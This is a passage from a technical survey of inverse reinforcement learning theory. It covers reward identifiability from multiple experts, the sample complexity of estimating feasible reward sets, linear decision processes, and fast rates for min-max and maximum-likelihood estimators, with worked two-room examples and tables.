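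| Switching earns 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Demonstrations from the second expert would soon distinguish the two rewards. Whether shaping terms cancel depends on the discount factor and the dynamics, so a reward change that doesn't affect one expert's behaviour usually affects the other's.

Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a system of linear equations. Give each expert its own value function, V₁ and V₂. Both must imply the same reward, so for every state and action

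V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′) | s, a] − V₂(s) + γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′) | s, a] = β log π₂(a | s) − β log π₁(a | s),

where E₁ and E₂ average over next states under each expert's dynamics. The policies determine the right-hand side. There are |S| × |A| equations and 2|S| unknowns, two for each state.

Adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy, so the policies can never determine that constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients on the left has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of linearly independent equations. The matrix depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so this condition can also be checked in advance.

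For the two rooms with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, suppose two different pairs of value functions solve the system. Let w₁ be the difference between the two candidates for V₁, and w₂ the difference between the two candidates for V₂. Subtracting one solution from the other removes the right-hand side. The equations for staying become 0.1 w₁ = 0.5 w₂ in each room, so w₂ = 0.2 w₁. The equation for switching from A becomes

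w₁(A) − 0.9 w₁(B) = 0.2 w₁(A) − 0.1 w₁(B),

which simplifies to w₁(A) = w₁(B). The two candidates for V₁ therefore differ by the same constant c in both rooms, and the corresponding rewards differ by 0.1c everywhere (own calculation). The system has four equations but only rank 3, so the remaining equation is a check. Two experts with different rewards will usually violate it, whereas nothing in one expert's demonstrations can contradict an anchor.

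The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and found the required rank of 35 in every one. The condition also held in a grid of 100 cells when the two experts had the same discount factor but different rates of unintended moves.

Cao and colleagues note that, with real data, the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies must not cause large errors in the solution. Suppose an observer of the two rooms estimates that the first expert stays in A with probability 0.81 instead of 0.80, and has every other probability right. Solving the equations for staying in and switching from A then gives an error in V₁(A) − V₁(B) of about 0.10 if the second discount factor is 0.5, and about 1.8 if it is 0.89 (own calculation). The reward is identifiable in both cases, but two experts who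 are nearly alike provide little usable information about it.

Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make the rank test misleading, because even a tiny error can raise a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues show that if every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true dynamics satisfy the rank condition whenever the second-smallest singular value of the test matrix built from the estimates exceeds ε √(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The test uses the second-smallest because the free constant makes the smallest always zero.

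### When more experts do not help

Some ambiguities remain no matter how many experts are observed. Suppose the state in the two-room example also records whether it is raining, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. An expert who loses 5 units of reward whenever it rains behaves the same as one who loses nothing, because neither can affect the rain. This stays true if the discount factor, the layout of the rooms or the climate changes. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never unique, even up to a constant, when part of the state evolves independently of the actions and of the rest of the state. They call that part an exogenous variable and note that such variables are common in economics, giving customer demand and stock prices as examples. The alternation of day and night in the commuter example is also exogenous.

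Restricting the class of rewards can remove this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues study a firm that decides each period how much to invest. Its state is its capital and a productivity level it cannot influence. Each takes 20 possible values, which gives 400 states. With two experts who faced different amounts of randomness in productivity, the matrix had rank 552, far below the required 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital after depreciation, and investment made it unique, without even a free constant.

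Their condition for linear rewards adds the d features to the system as extra columns. If the features are linearly independent and cannot combine into a constant reward, the weights are unique when the enlarged matrix has rank 2|S| + d. For the firm, 2|S| + d is 803, which is the rank they found. If some combination of the features is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d − 1 makes the reward unique up to a constant. The condition requires that no combination of features, apart from a constant, is a shaping term for both experts at once. This is weaker than the null-space condition for one expert, which rules out every combination that is a shaping term for that expert.

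Ambiguity in the reward that can't be removed may also be harmless. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with two experts' behavior gives an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when observing a third expert there would add no information about the reward. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward was never unique, but after four experts who faced different winds, further experts added no information. The recovered reward was good enough to train an optimal policy for a new wind pattern.

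This guarantee covers particular new environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward must be correct up to a constant to work under arbitrary new dynamics. They also show that the entropy bonus limits the ambiguity to shaping, and that other ways of encouraging varied choices may leave more ambiguity. For example, an expert who never takes an action reveals only that the action is bad enough to avoid. Rolland and colleagues write that their results extend to any strongly convex substitute for the entropy, but this result is a reason to check that claim carefully for experts who never take some actions.

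### A deadline as a source of variation

A single expert can supply the needed variation if it faces a deadline. Even if its reward is the same at every step, its policy changes as the deadline approaches because fewer future rewards remain. Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed this case for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to stochastic environments and to a known terminal reward.

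Suppose episodes in the two rooms last only two steps and there is no final reward. At the last step there is no future to consider, so the log-odds of staying in each room equal the reward for staying minus the reward for switching. At the first step, the log-odds in A equal the same reward difference plus 0.9 × (V(A) − V(B)), where V is the value with one step to go. Subtracting the last-step log-odds in A from the first-step log-odds and dividing by 0.9 gives V(A) − V(B), after which only a constant added to every reward remains unknown. If the expert faced no deadline, its choices would never reveal the reward difference and the value difference separately.

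For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues show that d + 1 steps are enough if the expert can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state within d moves. In the two-room example d is 1, so this gives the two steps used above. The method fails for the commuter because alternating between work and home hides the difference between the two, no matter how the deadline changes the other choices. The method also requires the observer to know when the expert expects the episode to end.

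### Choosing the experiments

If the expert is exactly optimal, a second environment only adds another set of inequalities, so two environments are rarely enough to make the reward parameters unique. Amin and Singh ask what an experimenter could learn by designing the environments. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of d states.

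Their procedure begins by finding the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and, at every step, lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. An optimal agent settles in the better state. One experiment can test up to d/2 pairs and halve the list of candidates, so finding the best state takes about log₂ d experiments, and finding the worst takes about log₂ d more.

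In each remaining state, the experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying there forever and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent gambles, its current state is worth no more than the gamble. A binary search on α, run for all states at once, finds the value at which the agent is indifferent in each state. The state's reward is then 1 − α on a scale where the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1.

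The number of experiments grows as log(d/ε), where ε is the largest error allowed on that scale. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 experiments suffice (own calculation). The recovered reward is unique up to a constant and a positive scale factor, unless the agent is indifferent between all states.

Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, and also study the case where the experimenter must choose from a limited list of environments. Their greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the environment whose worst-case result would rule out the largest volume of possible rewards. It is guaranteed to rule out nearly as much volume as the best strategy does with n experiments, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

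They tested the idea in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, where the experimenter could add or remove walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They first tried to recover these rewards from one maze at a time, using 100 random mazes and several settings of a standard method for choosing among the rewards that fit. The best of these attempts still had an error above 5 in its worst cell, more than half the largest reward.

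## How many samples are needed when the expert is exactly optimal

Even with unlimited demonstrations from an exactly optimal expert, many rewards fit the expert's behavior. A rule can pick one of them, but the error then depends on the rule as well as the data. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) instead estimates the set of all rewards that fit, called the feasible reward set, and leaves the choice of one for later. The estimation problem then has a single correct answer, so we can ask how many samples are needed to get close to it.

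Their setting has S states, A actions and undiscounted episodes of H steps. Every reward lies between −1 and 1, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities may change from step to step.

The distance between two rewards is the largest difference between them at any step, state and action. The distance from a reward to a set is its distance to the nearest member. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from any member of either set to the other set. For example, the intervals [0, 0.5] and [0, 0.6] are 0.1 apart, because 0.6 is 0.1 away from the nearest point of the first interval. If an estimated set is within ε of the true one, it has a member within ε of every feasible reward and no member more than ε from the nearest feasible reward.

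### Why demonstrations are not enough

An exactly optimal expert never takes an inferior action, so its demonstrations do not show where such an action leads, although the feasible set depends on this. In the two-room example, suppose that the expert always heads for room A, staying in A earns 1 and returning from B to A earns −4, so that A is worth 10 and B is worth 5. If switching from A always succeeds, the expert's policy is optimal as long as the reward for switching is at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 5.5. If the switch fails one time in ten and leaves the expert in A, the limit is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 5.05 (own calculation). The expert never tries to leave A, so no number of demonstrations would show which limit applies.

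Metelli and colleagues therefore let the learner query the environment. In each query, the learner picks a step, a state and an action, and sees one random next state and one action the expert would take in the chosen state. This access is called a generative model or simulator. It is a strong assumption, because in practice the learner can rarely choose which state the expert is in.

With such access, a deterministic expert's policy is cheap to learn. One query for each state and step reveals all of it, which makes HS queries. If the expert randomises between equally good actions, the learner must find out which actions it ever takes, but not how often. Rare actions are easy to miss. If the expert takes each of its actions with probability at least p, the learner may need as many as

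SH log(1/δ) / (8 log(1/(1 − p)))

queries on average, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This number grows without limit as p approaches zero.

The transition probabilities are much more expensive. Metelli and colleagues prove that the distance between the true and estimated sets is at most 2ρ, where ρ is the largest value over all steps h, states and actions of

(H − h + 1) × (m + Σ |p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)|), summing over next states s′.

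Here p̂ is the estimated transition probability, and m is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever takes the action and 0 otherwise. The first factor is the number of steps left, because a mistake about where an action leads can affect the reward at every remaining step.

### The number of queries

For any method that gets within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a problem on which it needs an average of at least

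(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

queries, even if it already knows the expert's policy. The result holds for at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, and for δ up to 1/32. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³ and the constant becomes 1/512.

There are HSA combinations of step, state and action, and the learner has to sample each one. To get the reward right to within ε, it needs transition probabilities accurate to about ε/H, because errors can accumulate over H steps. As in the Hoeffding bound for the two rooms, this takes a number of samples per combination proportional to (H/ε)².

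The proof combines two kinds of hard problem. In the first, one exceptional action, which the expert does not take, leads to a good state slightly more often than to a bad one. Every other action leads to either state with equal probability, and the agent remains in the state it reaches. For the expert's action to be optimal, the reward has to offset the exceptional action's advantage, so the learner must find the exceptional action. Finding it with greater certainty takes more samples, which gives the log(1/δ) term.

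In the second, the expert's action is equally likely to lead to each of many next states. Every other action makes half of these states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of states, and different patterns give different feasible sets. Distinguishing between the patterns takes a number of samples proportional to S.

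This factor of S arises because the learner must estimate the whole feasible set. For a single known value function V, the learner needs only the average of V over next states, which is one number for each action. But the feasible set contains rewards for many different V, including a V that is high in exactly the states whose probabilities the learner has overestimated. The estimate must work for all of them, so the learner needs the entire distribution over next states. Metelli and colleagues note that earlier analyses solved an easier problem because they tracked only one reference reward.

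A simple method matches the lower bound, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. It samples every combination of step, state and action equally often and computes the feasible set from the estimates. The table gives the numbers for 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, calculated for this report from the published formulas.

| | 10 states | 1,000,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that reveal a deterministic expert's policy | 120 | 12 million |
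| Lower bound for the feasible set | 29,000 | 1.35 × 10¹⁴ |
| Guarantee for uniform sampling | 7.3 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Making as many queries as the lower bound requires for a million states would take more than four years at a million queries per second. For ten states, the uniform-sampling guarantee is about 250,000 times the lower bound, so the two "match" only in how fast they grow, which is little help in planning an experiment. Both bounds are for the worst case, so an easy problem may need far fewer queries.

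### Simpler rewards can be harder to learn

When the reward depends only on the state, small errors in the transition probabilities can cause large errors in the feasible set, so the problem isn't necessarily easier even though there are fewer numbers to learn.

Suppose the floor is so slippery that, from either room, an agent reaches A with probability 0.55 if it heads for A and 0.45 if it heads for B. If the reward depends only on the room, an expert who always heads for A is optimal exactly when A earns at least as much as B. An observer who estimates the two probabilities in the wrong order would conclude that B earns at least as much as A. A reward of 1 in A and −1 in B is feasible under the true probabilities, but the nearest reward in the estimated set is 0 in both rooms, at a distance of 1 (own calculation). This mistake is easier to make when the two probabilities are closer, but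 the distance remains 1. If the reward could also depend on the action, adding a small bonus for heading for A would make the original reward fit the estimated probabilities.

Metelli and colleagues give a similar example for state-only rewards, and two more for other restrictions. If the reward must be the same at every step of the episode, an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can move the feasible set by at least 1/4. If every inferior action must be worse by a fixed margin, the estimated set can be empty. Their 2ρ bound therefore does not hold for these restricted classes, two of which, state-only and time-independent rewards, are common in applications.

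### Finding one reward that works

The earlier paper *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) has the more modest goal of finding a single nonzero reward that makes the expert's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. It assumes the policy is known and estimates the transitions from data. Its setting is discounted, with n states, k actions and a reward R that depends only on the state.

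The feasibility conditions given earlier for such rewards have the form F · R ≥ 0, with one vector F for each state and each action that the expert does not take there. F depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Komanduru and Honorio assume that some reward R whose absolute values sum to 1 satisfies F · R ≥ β for every F, where β is a positive margin. In the original two rooms, β is 1 for the expert who always heads for A. With the slippery floor, β is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 (own calculation).

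Their method minimises the sum of the absolute values of R, subject to F̂ · R ≥ 1 for every estimated vector F̂. Suppose that no entry of any F̂ is off by more than e. The reward that achieves the margin β, divided by β − e, still satisfies all the estimated constraints. The absolute values of the chosen reward R̂ therefore sum to at most 1/(β − e), since R̂ has the smallest such sum. Replacing F̂ by the true F changes the product with R̂ by at most e times that sum, so

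F · R̂ ≥ 1 − e/(β − e).

When e is at most β/2, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the recovered reward makes the expert's policy optimal in the true environment.

The required number of samples is

(64/(αβ²)) × (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² × log(4nk/δ),

where α is a lower bound on the probability of reaching each state in one step from the start. Komanduru and Honorio summarise this as order n² log(nk)/β². The slippery floor multiplies the requirement by 100, and if the two actions led to A equally often, no finite number would be enough. The summary treats α as a constant. But the probabilities of landing in the n states sum to one, so α is at most 1/n, and including it makes the bound grow at least as fast as n³ (own calculation).

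*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) shows that the same goal requires at least order n log n samples in the worst case. The proof uses a large family of two-action problems in which the expert's action always leads to every state with equal probability. The other action differs from problem to problem, and each problem has a reward that makes the expert's action optimal in that problem but in no other. To return a suitable reward, a learner must therefore identify which problem it faces.

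These numbers are smaller than the S²A of Metelli and colleagues partly because the success criterion is easier to meet. A reward of 1 in A and 0 in B satisfies it as well as 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B, and neither needs to be close to the expert's true reward. The criterion suits someone who wants to reproduce the policy in the same environment, but it provides no way to measure how much ambiguity remains.

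### Learning from recorded trajectories

In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) drop the assumption that the learner has a simulator. In their offline setting, the learner has K recorded episodes from some behaviour policy, which may be the expert's own. In each visited state, it also sees either an action the expert would take or a label showing whether the expert would ever take the recorded action.

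A learner with such data cannot estimate the reward equally well everywhere, because the recordings may not include some states. Zhao and colleagues therefore choose an evaluation policy and measure the error in its value, averaged over the states it visits. Every feasible reward comes from a value function V and a list of shortfalls g, so the learner estimates the rule that turns V and g into a reward. Zhao and colleagues compare the rewards that the true and estimated rules produce from the same V and g, and take the largest difference as the error. For any given measure of distance between two rewards, this standard is at least as strict as the Hausdorff distance.

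Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting, then subtracts from each reward a penalty that is larger where there are fewer data. With high probability, the estimated reward is then never above the true one. This pessimism matters if someone plans with the estimate, because a planner maximizes reward and would otherwise favor places where the estimate is too high by accident.

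For small ε, the required number of episodes is of order

H⁴ S C log N / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. C measures how well the recordings cover the places the evaluation policy visits, and is infinite if they miss any of them. N measures how many different value functions the estimate must handle. For a fixed list of 1,000 candidates, log N is at most about 7. For all value functions, it can be of order S, which makes the requirement proportional to S².

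If the data are complete expert trajectories and the evaluation policy is also the expert's, as is usual in IRL, the sample requirement falls to order H³ S log N / ε², provided rewards lie between −1 and 1. This guarantee covers only the expert's own behaviour.

In the online setting, the learner chooses its own actions and can ask for the expert's action in each state it reaches. It first explores until it has a policy that covers the whole environment well, then records episodes with that policy and applies the offline method. This takes order H⁴ S A log N / ε² episodes and bounds the error for every evaluation policy at once. The theorem requires ε to be at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for 10 states, 4 actions and 12 steps (own calculation). At practical accuracies, most of the episodes may be needed for exploration, which the formula leaves out.

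Zhao and colleagues also prove lower bounds of order H² S C min(S, A)/ε² offline and H³ S A min(S, A)/ε² online. Apart from powers of H and logarithms, these match the upper bounds for the full set when there are at least as many actions as states. Most environments have far more states than actions, which leaves a gap of a factor of S/A between the upper and lower bounds.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning "in a certain sense". Their offline rate is similar to the rate for learning a good policy under one known reward, except for an extra factor of log N. With a million states, this factor can multiply the number of samples needed by about a million.

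A fairer comparison is with reward-free exploration, in which an agent explores without seeing any rewards and must then find a good policy for whatever reward function it is given. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that this takes at least order H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, the same order as the bound for estimating the feasible set with a simulator. Both tasks require a model of the environment that is accurate enough for every reward at once.

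### Large and continuous state spaces

Bounds that grow with S are useless when the state is a camera image, and infinite when it is a continuous quantity such as position. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, analysed continuous states with discrete actions, using a simulator. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) later studied the same problem. PAC bounds, short for "probably approximately correct", are guarantees in terms of ε and δ like those above.

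Lazzati and colleagues study linear decision processes, in which both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features φ(s, a):

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ and p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′).

The vectors θ and μ(s′) are unknown and may differ from step to step. Every action value is also linear in the features, because Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · (θ + Σ μ(s′)V(s′)). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can therefore learn d weights for each step instead of a separate value for every state, and the number of samples it needs depends on d rather than S.

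This does not work for the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of expert samples must still grow in proportion to S, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query it in any state.

An example shows how this can happen (own construction). An episode starts in one of S equally likely states and lasts one step, in which the expert goes left or right. The features depend only on the direction, so a reward consists of one number for left and one for right, the same in every state. If the expert goes left everywhere, the feasible rewards are those for which left earns at least as much as right. If it goes right in just one state and left in the others, both directions must be optimal, so they must earn the same.

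A reward of 1 for left and −1 for right is in the first set but at distance 1 from the second. The learner must therefore rule out even a single exception. With a million states, a learner that has checked half a million would miss a randomly placed exception half the time. The linear structure restricts the rewards and the transitions, but not which of two equally good actions the expert takes.

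If the expert's policy is known, order H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration are enough, with no dependence on S. In a large linear problem, the expert's policy is harder to learn than the transitions, because the features make the transitions learnable while the expert's actions still have to be checked state by state. The opposite was true in the simulator setting with ten states, where the expert's policy took 120 queries and the transitions took at least 29,000.

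### Grading rewards by compatibility

The feasible set treats a reward under which the expert is almost optimal in the same way as one under which it does terribly. Lazzati and colleagues instead grade each reward r by how much return the expert gives up under it:

incompatibility of r = best possible return under r − expert's return under r.

Feasible rewards have an incompatibility of zero. In the left-right example, if left earns 1 and right earns −1, an expert who goes left in all but one of a million states loses 2 in that one state, so its average loss is 0.000002. A learner that misses the exception gets the feasible set badly wrong but estimates the incompatibility almost exactly (own calculation).

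To grade a reward, the learner needs the best possible return under that reward and the expert's return. It gets the first by exploring the environment without the expert and then planning for that reward. The expert's return is the sum over steps of θ · (the expert's average features at that step), so the demonstrations only have to provide the averages of d features at each step, not what the expert does in each state.

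Lazzati and colleagues show that, in linear decision processes, this takes on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration, ignoring other logarithmic factors. For a fixed set of features, neither bound depends on the number of states. The guarantee covers all linear rewards at once, although the algorithm scores one reward at a time and never computes the whole set.

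Here ε is an error in the return, not in the reward. If the learner accepts every reward with an estimated incompatibility of at most ε, then with high probability it accepts all the feasible rewards and none with a true incompatibility above 2ε. A higher threshold can allow for an expert who is slightly worse than optimal. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that linear dynamics are too strong an assumption for many real applications. They did not test the algorithm experimentally or give a lower bound for the linear case.

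Grading rewards by their incompatibility with the expert's behavior makes estimation easier, but it does not reduce the ambiguity. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, an expert chooses between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup, which are worth 1, 0.99 and −1 to her, so she always eats the muffin. A reward that gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1 has an incompatibility of only 0.01. A reward that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1 has the same incompatibility, even though it ranks her least preferred option first. More demonstrations cannot distinguish between these two rewards, because she eats the muffin in all of them.

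## How fast linear reward parameters are learned from a softmax expert

If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and the curvature matrix has no null space, a softmax expert's behaviour determines the weights. The estimation error then shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows, at a rate that depends on the estimator, the dynamics and how random the expert is. The main results come from *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour), which covers undiscounted episodes of fixed length and allows continuous states and actions.

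### Two ways to fit the weights

Maximum likelihood chooses the weights θ that make the recorded actions most probable. For each θ, solving the soft Bellman equation gives a softmax policy π_θ, and the loss to minimise is

L_ML(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log π_θ(a | s), summing over every step of every demonstration.

The min-max estimator minimises the loss behind the curvature matrix:

L_MM(θ) = J(θ) − θ · φ̂.

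Here J(θ) is the highest entropy-regularised return under θ, and φ̂ is the total feature vector of a trajectory, averaged over the demonstrations. J is a maximum over policies and the estimator minimises over θ, hence the name. Maximum causal entropy IRL solves the same problem.

The slope of J at θ is the average feature total of the softmax policy for θ. At the minimum, the fitted policy's average features therefore equal those in the demonstrations, unless a limit on the size of θ prevents this. This makes the min-max estimator a form of moment matching. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) proved in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that, for discounted problems with linear rewards, maximising the expected likelihood is the dual of finding the most random policy whose average features match the expert's. The reward weights are the multipliers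 on the matching constraints.

To see how the two losses are related, write the softmax formula for one step as

−β log π(a | s) = V(s) − r(s, a) − E[V(s′) | s, a].

Adding this up along a trajectory gives

−β Σ log π(a | s) = J − Σ r(s, a) + Σ luck,

where the luck at each step is V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a], the amount by which the next state turned out better than expected. The starting state contributes a similar term. The left-hand side is β times the trajectory's likelihood loss, and the first two terms on the right are its min-max loss.

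Luck averages to zero whatever policy the expert follows, so with unlimited demonstrations the min-max loss is β times the likelihood loss, and both have the same minimiser. If the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic, luck is zero in every trajectory, so the two estimators agree on every data set.

The losses also agree, even under random dynamics, when the reward class consists of the functions β log π(a | s) for π in some class of policies. These rewards have V = 0, so there is no luck term and min-max IRL is the same as behavioural cloning.

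### Why random dynamics complicate the likelihood

For any fixed policy, the entropy-regularised return is linear in θ. J is the maximum of these returns over policies, so both J and the min-max loss are convex. The likelihood loss adds the luck terms, which are differences between convex functions and need not be convex.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example with β = 1. The agent starts in state x. Action a leads to state y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. Only the second step earns a reward, which is θ_x for taking a in x, θ_y for taking a in y, and 0 for taking b. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the agent takes b, lands in y and then takes a. The table compares the losses at two parameter values and their midpoint. The likelihood figures are from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and the other two columns were calculated for this report.

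| (θ_x, θ_y) | Likelihood loss | Min-max loss | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| (−1, 3), halfway | 1.64 | 0.28 | 1.37 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 | 0.43 | 1.05 |

The likelihood loss here is higher at the halfway point than at both ends, so it is not convex. Downhill search may therefore stop at weights that do not minimize the loss, and it is unclear whether anyone can compute the maximum-likelihood weights efficiently when the dynamics are random.

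### The fast rate

Among weight vectors of length at most B_θ, let θ̂ minimise the min-max loss for n demonstrations and let θ* minimise it for unlimited demonstrations. If the expert is a softmax expert whose true weight vector has length at most B_θ, θ* is that vector. Otherwise, θ* is the best-fitting vector within the length limit.

The theorem measures the error in the curvature norm, (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H* (θ̂ − θ*), where H* is the curvature matrix at θ*. This gives more weight to errors that change the expert's behaviour more. Once n is large enough, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

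(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H* (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C × [d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²)].

C is a universal constant, B is the largest possible length of the total feature vector from any step to the end of the episode, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H*. The second term soon becomes negligible. Dividing the bound by λ gives a bound on the squared parameter error (the squared Euclidean distance between θ̂ and θ*).

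The effective dimension d* is the trace of ΣH*⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of total features across the expert's trajectories. If the model is correct, the expert's random choices contribute βH* to Σ, and therefore βd to the trace. Random dynamics contribute the rest, so d* is exactly βd when the dynamics are deterministic. In general, d* is at most B²/λ.

If the model is correct, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the fitted policy is at most the same bound divided by β, again up to a constant. This divergence is the average log ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to the expert's trajectories, and it is zero only if the policies behave identically.

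The theorem requires at least

C × [B_A log(1/δ)/(βλ)] × max(B_A d*/β, B)

demonstrations, with a different constant C. B_A is the largest possible length of the sum of feature advantages along a trajectory. It is at most 2B under deterministic dynamics, and at most 2B times the number of steps in general. A second version of the theorem has no minimum sample size, but multiplies the bound by up to (1 + 2B_A B_θ/β)².

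### How the proof works

The demonstrations enter the min-max loss in only one place. The observer can compute J from the features and the dynamics, so sampling error affects only φ̂. If Δ is the difference between φ̂ and its expected value, then

loss for the sample = loss for unlimited data − θ · Δ.

Sampling error therefore adds a linear term to the loss without changing its curvature. If the loss were exactly quadratic, this term would move the minimum by H*⁻¹Δ, and the squared error in the curvature norm would be ΔᵀH*⁻¹Δ. Since the covariance of Δ is Σ/n, the average squared error would be tr(ΣH*⁻¹)/n = d*/n.

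The actual loss is not quadratic, so the proof must bound how fast its curvature changes. For a direction ξ, let Z_ξ be the sum of advantages along a trajectory for the reward ξ · φ. The second derivative of J in direction ξ is the average of Z_ξ²/β. Differentiating again in a direction ζ gives the average of Z_ξ² Z_ζ/β². Since |Z_ζ| is at most B_A times the length of ζ, moving the weights by a distance x changes the curvature in any direction by a factor of at most exp(B_A x/β). This property is called pseudo-self-concordance.

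Within a distance β/B_A of θ*, the curvature therefore stays within a factor of e of its value at θ*. The minimum sample size ensures that θ̂ is close enough to θ* for the error in the curvature norm to be at most 1.58 times the square root of ΔᵀH*⁻¹Δ. Farther away, the loss might flatten so much that a small tilt moves the minimum a long way.

The last step bounds Δ with a vector form of Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account. With probability at least 1 − δ,

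√(ΔᵀH*⁻¹Δ) ≤ √(2d* log(2/δ)/n) + 4B log(2/δ)/(n√λ).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two terms in the theorem, up to constants.

The excess loss, meaning how far the unlimited-data loss at θ̂ is above its minimum, is at most (θ̂ − θ*) · Δ. If the first factor is bounded only by the size of the whole parameter set, then only Δ shrinks, and the bound falls as n^(−1/2). The proof improves on earlier work by using the curvature argument to show that both factors shrink as n^(−1/2), so their product falls as 1/n. Reducing the bound by a factor of 10 therefore takes 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100 times.

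Earlier bounds on excess loss, including one by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), had the slower rate and grew with the square of the episode length. Earlier guarantees for the parameters themselves required the data to cover every state. The new theorem requires only positive curvature, although states the expert rarely visits can still make λ small and the parameter error large. The fast rate applies to the squared error, so halving the distance between θ̂ and θ* still takes about four times as many demonstrations.

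### No estimator can do much better

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound that holds near any weights with positive curvature in every direction. For any neighbourhood of those weights, however small, and large enough n, every estimator has a squared curvature-norm error above cβd/n with probability at least 1/2 for some expert in that neighbourhood, so knowing the weights roughly in advance does not improve the rate.

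The proof places at least 8^d weight vectors in a small region, far enough apart that a sufficiently accurate estimate would identify the correct one. Identifying it takes at least 3d bits of information. Experts with these weights behave so similarly that n trajectories provide at most d/4 bits, so any method must often pick the wrong vector.

With deterministic dynamics and a correct model, d* = βd, so the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate up to logarithmic factors, but their constants are far apart. The lower bound's constant c is about 0.00014, while the main term of the upper bound is about 37βd/n for δ = 0.05 (own calculation from the constants in the proofs). In classical large-sample theory, the average error is βd/n, which is a better guide for planning an experiment.

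Behavioural cloning can achieve the same rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a d/n bound for cloning when the logarithm of the policy is linear in d features, up to a normalising term. IRL therefore requires fewer demonstrations when a few reward weights generate a policy that needs many parameters to describe directly, and cloning requires fewer in the opposite case.

### Predictable experts reveal less

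In a one-step example with two actions (own calculation), the first action has a feature of 1, the second has a feature of 0, and β = 1. The expert takes the first action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The curvature is p(1 − p) and the effective dimension is 1, so for large n the average squared error in the curvature norm is about 1/n whatever the value of θ. Dividing by the curvature and taking the square root gives a standard error for θ of about 1/√(np(1 − p)).

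| θ | Probability of first action | Expected second actions in 400 | Standard error, n = 400 | Minimum n for the theorem, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 200 | 0.10 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 48 | 0.15 | 700 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.7 | 0.61 | 11,100 |

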